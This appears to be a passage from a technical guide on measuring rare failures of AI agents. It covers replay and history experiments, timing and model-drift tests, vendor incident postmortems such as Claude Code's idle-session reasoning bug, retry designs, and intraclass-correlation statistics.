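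Finding this fault requires comparing a restored copy, at each step, with a separate live run or with a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions. Comparing restored copies with each other would never have found it. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the script retried each tool until it worked and the final grade never changed.

To measure a failure rate, it's enough for replays, each with its own seed, to fail as often as live attempts would from the same point. They don't all need to match the recording. Explaining why one particular run failed does require an exact match, which may be impossible with a vendor's model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, none of four comparable pairs of answers matched.

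They also found that a restore can fail without giving an error. In AppWorld, another simulated environment, copying the saved database files back had no effect because the program kept using a version in memory. Only a fingerprint taken after the restore revealed the problem.

### What the agent sees and the world it acts on

Suppose that at message 12 the agent didn't just misread the order but wrongly canceled it. The mistake now exists both in the history, where the agent can read about it, and in the database, where the order is gone. Either could lead to the false refund confirmation at message 40, and editing the history tests only one of them. Four arms separate the two:

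| | Database as the session left it | Database with the order restored |
|---|---|---|
| **History as recorded** | Unedited replay | Changes only the world |
| **History without the mistake** | Changes only what the agent sees | Changes both |

Editing the history while leaving the database alone measures the effect of what the agent is shown, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a direct effect. It can also create a situation that would never occur in real use. If the edited history describes an active order but the database lists it as canceled, the agent may fail because of that contradiction. To measure the mistake's total effect, the tester has to change both the history and the database, or rerun the session from a point before message 12.

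The state of the agent's environment can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which programming agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the testers reset the code to a correct version before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to work from code containing their own earlier changes.

Li and colleagues replayed the user's original messages after changing the model's replies, but a real user might have responded differently to the changed replies. Their results therefore hold only for the recorded messages. In the shop, for example, a customer might have noticed a wrong cancellation at message 13 and complained, but a replay of the recorded messages cannot include that complaint.

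A model's behavior can depend on the source of a statement as well as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers moved the same wrong claim from the model's own thoughts to a message from a user, tool or memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a design with eight history arms that would separate the effects of length, errors and source, but they haven't run it. A tester who suspects that an agent trusts its own earlier statements too much could add an arm that presents the same statement as a tool result.

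### A hundred turns of retained history

When performance falls over a long conversation, the requests may have become harder. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that over eight successive requests, code lost some previously correct behavior on 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model. But each request added a requirement, and they ran each conversation only once per model, so these figures combine the effects of history, difficulty and chance.

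Şenol controlled the difficulty in a second study, with conversations of 100 turns. Each turn reported events, such as a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse, and asked a question whose answer depended on everything reported so far. In one arm, the model saw the full history. In the other, it saw only the latest message and a correct summary of the current state, which a separate program produced. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) each went through 30 conversations per arm.

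With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It also fell in conversations whose questions stayed easy. In those conversations, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

That is a very large effect, but the summary changes three things at once: it shortens the prompt, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies a correct state that the model would otherwise have to work out. Şenol therefore presents the summary as a remedy and doesn't claim to know which change matters. An arm with only the user's messages would have shown how much harm the replies did, but the 100-turn study didn't include one. The models tested are also well behind the best of 2026. When Şenol tried a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, even the hardest questions were too easy for the study's calibration.

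As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, the similarity in wording between its repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. A failure that repeats on every replay may still depend entirely on the history, because a model that has adopted a wrong state can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

### Finding the step where a session went wrong

If the history does matter, the tester will want to know where the failure began. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly goes back to a chosen step, has the agent decide again and runs the session to its end. If the failure is much less common in these reruns, the original decision at that step may have caused it.

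Going back to step 3 also gives the agent a new chance at steps 4, 5 and 6, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step where deciding again still makes a clear difference, because after that step the agent is committed to the failure.

Some failures require two mistakes. If a refund goes wrong only when the agent both misreads the order and skips a check, correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over the different combinations of other steps held fixed. Editing one turn at a time can also miss a cause. If the agent stated the same wrong amount in two replies and either is enough to mislead it, changing only one will have no effect.

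Shah validated the method on small artificial models with known causes. The method found the decisive step in a three-step example. In another example, it assigned two steps responsibilities of 0.44 and 0.45, when the correct total was 0.91. These tests show that the arithmetic works, but not how well the method finds causes in real agents' sessions. The method also doesn't cover tools with real side effects, such as issuing refunds.

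Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested a related method on real programming tasks. The value of a prefix (the run up to a given step) is the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from there. In a failed run, this value starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, and they looked for the steps where it dropped. They rebuilt intermediate states of 47 failed runs by one agent and 60 by another. For the first agent, they made an average of 331 new continuations per run.

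For the first agent, they could rebuild 74% of the runs they tried, and they dropped the rest because the programs printed values that changed each time. In all five runs they tested, restarting with an empty history gave success rates consistent with ordinary fresh attempts. When they measured 30 points again with new seeds, the median difference was zero and the largest was 0.38. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, partly because 30 of the 47 failures developed gradually.

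Shen and colleagues also used four language models as judges, asking them to name the first mistake in each of the first agent's failed transcripts. This directly tests Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection. The chance of success did not drop at 64 of 95 steps that the judges named. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers picked the decisive step. Two of the judges also named a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

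Shen and colleagues chose tasks on which the agent had succeeded in two to six of eight attempts, so failures were common. None of these studies applied the method to an agent that fails once in a hundred sessions. It should suit such an agent well, because the value has to fall from 99% to zero somewhere in the failed run, and a drop that large is easy to see with few attempts.

In the forty-message session, the tester could restart the agent from message 20 and make twenty attempts. If nearly all succeed, the trouble started after that message, and if nearly all fail, it started earlier. Repeating this with the remaining half narrows a single sharp drop in the success rate to one message after about six rounds, or 120 attempts. That is fewer than the 299 fresh attempts it can take to see a failure that occurs 1% of the time. Locating a gradual decline would take more attempts, and the decline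 might have no single starting point.

If the agent still succeeds 99% of the time when restarted just before its last reply, the recorded failure probably happened by chance and not because of the history. If half of those attempts fail, something earlier raised the risk, and comparing the history arms can identify it. That earlier event may itself have happened by chance. Suppose the agent misreads an order in 2% of sessions, and half of those sessions end in a false confirmation. The failure rate is then 1%, and the shop could reduce it by preventing the misreading or by stopping the agent from relying on it later.

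## Varying when the test is run

An agent's failure rate can depend on when it runs, even with the same history, files and settings. Timing covers four separate variables, and each needs its own test design.

| Variable | What could change | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day and week | Load on the servers | Run the same cases in fixed time slots on many days |
| Change over weeks | Model, agent software or instructions | Keep repeating a frozen set of cases, and rerun the old version beside the new one |
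| Gap between turns in a session | Expired caches, trimmed history | Pause sessions for different lengths of time |
| Spacing between attempts | Carry-over, bursts of errors | Run the same attempts bunched together and spread out |

### Running every arm in every time slot

Suppose the shop wants to know whether long histories cause false refund confirmations. It runs 1,000 fresh sessions in the morning and 1,000 long ones in the afternoon. The history has no effect, but the service fails in 1% of all sessions in the morning and 3% in the afternoon. The shop can expect about 10 failures in the fresh sessions and 30 in the long ones. If both groups had the same failure rate, a split that uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tests, so the shop would confidently but wrongly conclude that long histories cause the failures.

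Blocking prevents this mistake. The tester divides the test into time slots and runs every arm in each slot, in random order. If each arm runs 500 sessions in the morning and 500 in the afternoon, both arms have about 20 failures, because the bad afternoon affects them equally. The coin-toss pairs described earlier are the smallest possible blocks.

If each slot has the same number of attempts from both arms, and the arms are equally likely to fail, a failure is as likely to come from one arm as the other, however bad the slot was, so the quick check on failure counts still works. If broken runs leave the numbers unequal, the tester can use the same assumption to calculate how many failures to expect from an arm in each slot. For a slot with N attempts, a of them from that arm, and m failures across both arms, the expected number is m × a/N. The Mantel–Haenszel test adds up these expected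 numbers over the slots and compares the total with the arm's actual failures.

Blocking by time keeps the comparison between arms fair, but the measured failure rate can still depend on when the test runs. If every block runs at 3 a.m., the test measures the failure rate at that hour, which may differ from the rate at other times.

### Time of day and week

Demand for hosted models follows a daily cycle. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recorded the fewest requests between 6 and 8 a.m. and the most between 3 and 4 p.m. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that daily and weekly cycles persisted over a year even as the mix of models and requests changed a great deal. Early morning and mid-afternoon, on both weekdays and weekends, are therefore sensible times for a first test.

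To test whether the time of day affects the failure rate, the tester makes each time slot an arm of the experiment. Detecting an increase from 1% in the morning to 2% in the afternoon takes about 2,500 attempts in each slot. If all of them run on one day, an outage or another event specific to that day could look like an effect of the time of day. Spreading them over two weeks takes about 180 attempts per slot per day and gives 14 comparisons between the morning and afternoon of the same day.

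Testers usually can't see a vendor's server load, but they can estimate it roughly from response times. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran a GPT-4.1 agent on the same task over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance stayed fairly stable.

Logs from ordinary use are much weaker evidence than a blocked test. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a programmer used Claude to analyze thousands of their own Claude Code sessions and estimate how much reasoning the model did at each hour of the day. The highest hourly estimate was 2.6 times the lowest before March 8, 2026, and 8.8 times the lowest afterwards. The analysis cites this as a sign that Anthropic had begun rationing reasoning according to load.

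But the highest figure came from an hour with only 13 samples, and the next highest from an hour with 50. Without those two hours, the ratio after March 8 is 2.6, the same as before that date. The programmer may also have done different kinds of work at different hours. bcherny, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied that the software had begun hiding the reasoning from users, which affected the logs, and that default settings had changed in February and March. A blocked test would have given the agent the same tasks at every hour, with the settings fixed.

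### Three months of the same physics question

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for daily and weekly cycles. From August 5 to October 31, 2025, they sent the same physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours. The question concerned two batteries and two light bulbs and asked which of four statements were correct. Each statement judged correctly earned a quarter of a point. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 points, with a standard deviation of 0.260, and the scores showed no significant trend over the three months.

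Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten scores in each time slot and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different lengths. Six waves passed their significance test, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. None had a period of 24 hours. They explain this by a daily rhythm that differs across the week, which would produce waves at about 21 and 28 hours instead. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the slot averages to the six waves and calculate that the waves together can move the score by 0.139 from lowest to highest.

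That share doesn't fit the wave sizes in their own table. A wave with amplitude A, meaning that it rises and falls by A around its average, has a variance of A²/2. The six amplitudes lie between 0.0144 and 0.0165, so the waves have a combined variance of about 0.0007. Their figures imply a variance of about 0.0069 for the slot averages, which makes the waves' share about 10%. Adding up the squared amplitudes without halving them gives the published 20%. (The other possibility is that the share is right and the table's amplitudes are too small by a factor of √2.)

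A bigger problem is that chance alone would produce nearly all the variation between slots. Even if GPT-4o never changed, averages of ten scores would vary with a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.082. The observed standard deviation was about 0.083, which leaves only a few per cent of the variance for real changes over time.

Chance could also explain the six waves. The analysis covered 87 wave frequencies and tested each separately at the 5% level, so about four would pass by chance. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass about a quarter of the time. The waves that pass are also the largest, which inflates their share of the variance.

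The study's results are thus compatible with no daily or weekly rhythm, but also with a modest one, since real variation between slots with a standard deviation of up to about 0.03 would fit too. A stronger test would fit the waves to the first six weeks and check whether they predict the scores in the next six. Even a confirmed rhythm would apply only to one model answering one multiple-choice question without tools, with an average score far from the 99% of an agent that rarely fails. Although nobody has yet demonstrated such a rhythm, the study's advice to spread measurements evenly over at least a full week is still sensible, because it is easy to follow and would protect against one.

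### Does server load explain it?

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that when demand is high, vendors may save computing power by shortening prompts, switching to compressed models or choosing from a smaller vocabulary. They didn't measure the load or any of these practices. They propose testing the idea by repeating the experiment with a model on private servers, where other people's demand can't affect it.

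Anthropic has denied doing this with its own models, writing in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." This doesn't directly contradict Tschisgale and Wulff, who tested an OpenAI model. The denial also concerns deliberate policy, and load can change an agent's output unintentionally. For example, rounding varies with the number of requests in a batch, and in the incident Anthropic was explaining, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to misconfigured servers. Testing at different times is therefore still necessary despite a vendor's denial, but finding a real time-of-day effect isn't enough to conclude that the vendor is secretly saving money.

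### Change over weeks

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) tested four GPT models at intervals over 18 months on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials. GPT-4's error deviated from its average by at most 9%, and GPT-4o's by up to 43%. They traced the 43% deviation to a change in the service on November 20, 2024. The smaller deviations are harder to interpret without knowing how much the error varies between runs on the same day.

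*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper way to detect changes. The method sends a model the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the probabilities the service reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the method compares their averages over two periods. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large. Checking every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

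They monitored 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months. They found an average of 2.2 likely changes per model per year at one vendor, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. If changes come at random, a three-week test has about a 12% chance of including a change at Fireworks' rate and about a 5% chance at Chutes' rate.

Of the services that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, only 23% report probabilities. To detect changes in the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the first word of the answer. Even at temperature zero, the model can give either answer to such a prompt, and a tiny change in the model can make it give the same answer every time. The researchers find these prompts by trying random ones three times each and keeping those that get different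 answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most services.

Either check could run every hour during a long test of an agent. After an alarm, the tester would analyze the earlier and later attempts separately, though the failure rate may not have changed. The absence of an alarm is less informative, because these checks query the model directly and can't detect a change in the agent's own instructions, memory or history handling. Repeating a small set of complete agent tasks every day tests those parts too.

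The same problem arises when a team measures a 1% failure rate in June, repairs the agent and measures 0.5% in July. The repair may have worked, or the vendor may have updated the model. To tell which, the team has to keep the unrepaired agent and run it again in July, in the same time slots as the repaired one.

### Daily scores on GardenBench

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests models on about 100 short tasks, such as decoding ciphers, solving logic puzzles and identifying birds in photographs. Runs start at 2 a.m. Eastern time, so the time of day doesn't affect comparisons between days. The models don't use tools and get one try per task in each run.

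Between August 17 and 31, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. Sol led on August 17, but GPT-5.5 led on August 23 and 26. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and get worse after release and argue for daily monitoring.

Chance could easily explain those reversals, and the paper doesn't estimate how much scores vary by chance. Suppose each model has ten tasks that it passes half the time, and its results on the rest never change. Its daily score would then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If two such models truly differed by one point, the weaker one would score higher on about a third of days. The two DeepSeek models' scores fluctuated most, but these models took only the 35 text tasks because they can't process images, and a score based on fewer tasks varies more by chance.

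In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score on July 26, and its score dropped the next day. OpenAI announced on July 29 that it had altered the model. The change may have caused the drop, but scores also usually fall by chance after a record day. Running all the tasks twice on the same night would cost about $50 more and show how much scores vary between runs made close together. A difference between days would be evidence of a change only if it clearly exceeded that variation.

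### The Claude Code idle-session fault

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed on April 7. A change on March 26 affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, and it removed the instruction four days later after a broader test showed a 3% drop in performance. Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

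Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Its prompt cache discards a session's stored calculations after a period of inactivity, so the server has to process the whole history again when the user comes back. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an engineer's extreme example, a session with 900,000 tokens of history. Anthropic wanted to make resuming these sessions faster and cheaper by clearing the older reasoning once, when the user returned.

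Once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so each request kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind its current action was lost. The agent kept working, but with less and less record of why it was doing what it did. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

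The change passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Tests that start a fresh session and finish within an hour could not trigger the fault. Staff missed it partly because of two unrelated experiments. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the software displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version.

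The bug was hard for reviewers to spot for a different reason, because it arose from the interaction between Claude Code's history handling, the model service and the reasoning feature. When Anthropic later gave its code-review tool all the relevant code, the tool found the bug using Claude Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10.

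Idle sessions may be common among heavy users, although Anthropic describes them as a corner case. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had 11 such sessions open when the explanation appeared, and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones. One user's habits don't show how many people the fault affected. A company could find out by counting how many sessions in its logs resume after gaps of each length.

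### Crossing session age with idle time

The fault appeared only when the agent had earlier reasoning to lose, the conversation paused for more than an hour, and the agent then did more work. A test that varies only the length of the conversation or only the length of the pause could miss it, so the design has to combine the two.

| Turns before the gap | No gap | 50-minute gap | 70-minute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
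| 2 | Normal | Normal | Little earlier reasoning to lose |
| 20 | Normal | Normal | Earlier reasoning lost on every later turn |

An ordinary fresh-session test covers only the top left cell, and an uninterrupted long session covers the cell below it. The fault would appear most clearly in the bottom right cell. The tester can compare the effect of a gap in the two rows to learn whether it does more harm in long sessions.

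Each session should continue for at least five turns after the gap, because the faulty software behaved as Anthropic had intended on the first turn and differently only on later ones. The later tasks should also depend on something the agent worked out before the gap, such as why it rejected an obvious repair. Otherwise the agent could lose its reasoning and still succeed.

A session with a 70-minute gap is also 70 minutes older than one without, so either idleness or age could explain a failure after the gap. An additional arm can distinguish these causes by spreading its messages over the same total time, with no pause longer than ten minutes. If only the session with the long pause goes wrong, the cause is idleness rather than age.

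If the gap raises the failure rate on these tasks from 5% to 20%, detecting the difference takes about 85 sessions per cell. The sessions can all wait at the same time in separate environments, so the gap adds little more than an hour to the test. Moving the computer's clock forward would be faster, but it wouldn't make the vendor's server discard its cache.

A tester who can see the full prompts doesn't need to count failures. The software cleared the reasoning every time the condition was met, so one long session with a 70-minute gap would have been enough to reveal the bug. In the saved prompts, the older reasoning should disappear once and new reasoning should build up afterwards. With the bug, each turn's prompt would have contained only one block of reasoning. The number of cached tokens, which the earlier checklist includes, would also have stayed low after the first turn.

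Anthropic's engineers knew the threshold was an hour. An outside tester could start with gaps of one minute, ten minutes, two hours and a day, then narrow down the range in which the behavior changes.

### Spacing between attempts

Running all the attempts close together can miss a fault that occurs only at certain times. One of the possible faults in the shop's log made every session fail for about fourteen minutes a day. A tester who ran 1,000 attempts in a single ten-minute burst would have about a 98% chance of missing that period entirely, and would then wrongly conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate was below 0.3%. Running one attempt every ten minutes would catch the fault on the first day, with 144 attempts.

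A regular schedule can also miss a fault indefinitely if the intervals are too long. Attempts that start exactly on the hour will never encounter a problem that lasts from 2:20 to 2:34 every afternoon. Choosing a random minute within each hour avoids this.

The spacing of attempts can affect the failure rate as well as the chance of detecting a fault. To measure this, a tester can run the same cases in three patterns: all at once, one straight after another, and one every ten minutes. The tester should use the same number of attempts for each pattern and run each on several days, in random order. If more attempts fail when they all run at once, that would suggest they are competing for memory or exceeding the vendor's limit on requests. If failures are common only when attempts follow one another closely, carry-over is more likely, and the tester should check the resets again. The spread-out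 pattern is usually closest to live use, since the shop's customers arrive at different times.

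## Reading a low but steady failure rate

Suppose the shop's agent fails on about 1% of attempts every day for two weeks, in the mornings and afternoons alike. A rate that steady looks like chance, but three quite different faults could produce it:

- Even risk: every case fails 1% of the time.
- Bad cases: one case in a hundred always fails, and the rest never do.
- Bad sessions: one session in a hundred meets a hidden condition, such as a misconfigured server, and every attempt in that session then fails.

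The tester can't distinguish these cases by rerunning the whole test, because each would again give a failure rate of about 1%. The tester has to retry the failed attempts instead.

### Retrying the failures

The table shows how often each kind of retry should fail, after an attempt that failed.

| Retry | Even risk | Bad cases | Bad sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same case, same session | 1% | 100% | 100% |
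| Same case, fresh sessions | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Other cases, same session | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Other cases, fresh sessions | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 cases once each, in separate sessions, and ten fail. The tester then reruns each of those ten cases 20 times in fresh sessions, for a total of 200 reruns. If every run has the same 1% risk of failure, about 2 of the 200 will fail. If the failures came from bad cases, which fail every time, all 200 will fail. If they came from bad sessions, in which a hidden condition causes failure, about 2 will fail, because a fresh session has only a 1% chance of meeting that condition. The reruns can't distinguish an even risk from bad sessions, so the tester should also retry each failed case once before closing its original session. Probably none of those ten retries will fail if the risk is even, and all ten will if the sessions are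 bad.

A single fresh rerun of each case would be enough to distinguish a small risk shared evenly by all cases from bad cases that always fail. The other 19 reruns help detect cases that fail only some of the time. If the failures come from a tenth of all cases, each of which fails 10% of the time, about 20 of the 200 reruns will fail. If half the original failures came from bad cases and half from chance, about 100 will fail, but the total would be the same if all ten rerun cases failed half the time. The tester should therefore look at the count for each case as well as the total. A case that passes all 20 reruns could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, by the upper bound given earlier for clean tests.

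A retry in the same session may fail only because the agent can see its earlier failed attempt and is misled by it. Comparing different histories, as described earlier, can separate this effect from that of a condition such as a bad server.

If the case itself is bad, the next step is to try similar cases and find out which feature triggers the failure. If the failing case is an order paid for with two gift cards, the tester could try other orders paid for that way, and the same order paid for by credit card. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes an agent system for education in Vietnam, examined 142 failures from a run of 500 tasks. Of these, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure. Failures may therefore often come in groups of similar cases, but the figure needs a baseline, because some unrelated failures would also match. The earliest failure, for example, could match any of 141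 later ones.

The recorded steps can also help distinguish chance failures from bad cases. When an agent left out a required step and failed, *AeroCopilotBench* checked whether the same model had carried out that step in either of its two other runs of the task. Ten of the 12 models had done so for more than half of the steps they omitted. Those models could evidently perform most of the steps they had left out, which points to chance more than to a bad case.

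### Retries, repairs and who is harmed

If every task has the same 1% chance of failing, the harm spreads across all customers. An automatic retry then works 99% of the time, provided something detects the failure and the first try has done no damage. A lasting fix has to make the agent less likely to choose wrongly. *Capable but Unreliable* argues that failures of this kind call for tighter constraints on the agent's choices, not a better model.

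With bad cases, retries only add cost and delay, as the gift-card example showed. Most customers never see a failure, so the problem barely changes the average satisfaction score. Once someone finds the trigger, though, they can test a repair with a handful of attempts that meet it.

When a session is bad, retrying in the same conversation prolongs the trouble, and starting a new session nearly always ends it. Software that opens a new session after detecting a failure would therefore protect most customers until engineers find the hidden condition. Bad sessions harm only a few people at a time, but each of them may see several failures in a row and reasonably conclude that the agent is broken.

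### Why the first failure doesn't count

Only the 20 reruns of each case are evidence of how often it fails, because they were counted whether they passed or failed. The original attempt was always a failure, since the tester would not have chosen a case that passed. With an even risk, adding the original failures to the reruns would give about 12 failures in 210 attempts, or 5.7%, nearly six times the true rate.

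The reruns estimate the failure rate of cases that have already failed once. This can be much higher than the overall rate because cases that fail often are more likely to be among the ten. If f is a case's own failure rate, the expected rate in the reruns is the average of f² over all cases divided by the average of f. For example, if one case in ten fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the overall rate is 1%, but the expected rate in the reruns is 0.001/0.01, or 10%.

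Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that choosing a rule and estimating its benefit from the same data can mislead. They gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna five attempts at each of seven programming issues and looked for the best moment to abandon a run and start again. Restarting after 16 model calls appeared to raise the success rate by 2.3 percentage points. The whole gain came from one attempt that was still running at call 16 and later failed, on an issue that the other four attempts had solved early. The restart rule produced no gain on seven new issues and lowered the success rate by four percentage points on five harder ones.

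Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by making new runs. In each of 30 recorded runs, they had picked a point where restarting looked better than continuing, and they predicted from earlier measurements that 45% of restarts there would succeed. Of 240 new restarts at these points, 39% succeeded. Selection would produce a shortfall like this, but the 95% interval for the difference (−15 to +4 points) includes zero. Restarting still did much better than continuing, which had an estimated 26% chance of success.

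### Attempts that fail together

Attempts that share a case or a session form a cluster. If they tend to have the same result, they provide less information than their number suggests. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. Let τ² be the variance of the true failure rates between clusters and w the average chance variation within them, as in the earlier formula for dividing attempts among cases. Then

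ρ = τ² / (τ² + w)

When each result is scored as failure or no failure, τ² + w equals p(1 − p), where p is the overall failure rate. If every cluster has the same failure rate, ρ is 0. If every cluster either always fails or never does, ρ is 1. If one cluster in ten fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, ρ is about 0.09.

After one failure in a cluster, another attempt in the same cluster fails with probability

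p + ρ(1 − p)

When p is 1%, those three values of ρ give failure rates of 1%, 100% and 10%, which match the 2, 200 and 20 failures in 200 reruns. The rerun test therefore also measures ρ.

To see how clustering affects precision, take a cluster of m attempts. If they were independent, the number of failures would have a variance of m × p(1 − p). Correlation adds ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of attempts. The total is m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], so clustering multiplies the variance by

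1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

Suppose a tester runs 300 attempts, ten per session, and the correlation between attempts in the same session, ρ, is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.8% on the failure rate, instead of the 1% it would give for 300 independent attempts. That bound is only approximate, and a test with no failures can't measure ρ, so its value has to come from earlier tests. Making only one attempt per session avoids this within-session correlation.

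If the attempts in a session either all fail or all succeed, the correlation ρ within a session is 1, and 1,000 attempts in 100 sessions of ten provide only as much information as 100 independent attempts. At a 1% failure rate, the test then has a 37% chance of containing no failures, whereas 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly contain some.

Even a modest intraclass correlation (ρ) matters when clusters are large. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models for flattery and undue agreement, but they came from only 350 prompts, about 25 responses per prompt. With a ρ of 0.171, the design effect was 5.15, so the responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones.

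A tester who has to use clustered attempts should account for the clustering in the analysis. One common method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random. Here it should redraw whole sessions rather than single attempts. Another is the beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters, with one extra parameter for the correlation within them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes this model for model graders because repeated judgments of the same item were strongly correlated for every model and prompt it examined. The ordinary binomial model was overconfident and biased on such data.

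### Do the sessions really differ?

Over eight sessions, a browser agent trying to log in to a practice website failed on 2 of 10 attempts, then 4 of 10, 1 of 10, 5 of 10, 6 of 10, 4 of 10, 4 of 9 and 8 of 20. The failure rates range from 10% to 60%, which suggests that something changed between sessions. A chi-square test shows whether chance could explain the spread.

Across the eight sessions, 34 of 89 attempts failed, or 38.2%. If every session had that rate, a session of ten attempts would have 3.82 failures on average, with a variance of 10 × 0.382 × 0.618 = 2.36. For each session, the tester squares the difference between the actual and expected failures and divides the result by the variance. The session with one failure contributes most, (1 − 3.82)²/2.36, or about 3.4. The contributions add up to about 7.6.

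The test has seven degrees of freedom because the overall rate came from the same eight sessions. Chance alone would give a total of 7 on average, and a total of 7.6 or more about 37% of the time. The counts therefore show no variation beyond chance.

Dividing 7.6 by 7 gives an estimated design effect of 1.08, and so a ρ of about 0.01. But there were only eight sessions, and by a rough calculation the counts would also fit a ρ as high as 0.35, so they don't prove that the sessions were all alike, either.

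The chi-square test becomes unreliable when the expected number of failures per session is below about five. For rare failures, the tester can instead count how many failures occur in the same session. Suppose there are ten failures in 100 sessions of ten attempts each. If the failures occur at random, there is a 34% chance that at least two share a session, but less than a 1% chance that three do. Three failures in one session would be good evidence of a bad session.

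### Anthropic's misrouted requests

Anthropic had a bad-session fault in August and September 2025, which it explains in the postmortem quoted earlier. On August 5, its software began misrouting some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window, and these servers gave worse answers. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing made it more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.

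The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many.

The same fault can affect very different percentages of requests and users, and the difference depends partly on stickiness, which means keeping a conversation on one server. Suppose each user sends 100 requests, and 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong server. If the software routed every request independently, 55% of users would have at least one bad request. If each user's requests instead came in ten conversations of ten, and every conversation stayed on one server, about 8% of users would be affected, but most of them would have ten bad requests in a row.

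Stickiness also affects testing. During the first weeks, 300 requests in separate conversations would have had about a 91% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. If the same number of requests had come from ten long conversations that each stayed on one server, the chance would have been about 8%. An engineer who opened a fresh session to check a complaint would nearly always have reached a correct server and found nothing wrong.

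Two other faults overlapped with this one. Starting August 25, a misconfiguration on one type of server occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai characters. The third fault came from a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes. Its behavior also depended on what had run before and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so every request would have seemed equally likely to fail to a user.

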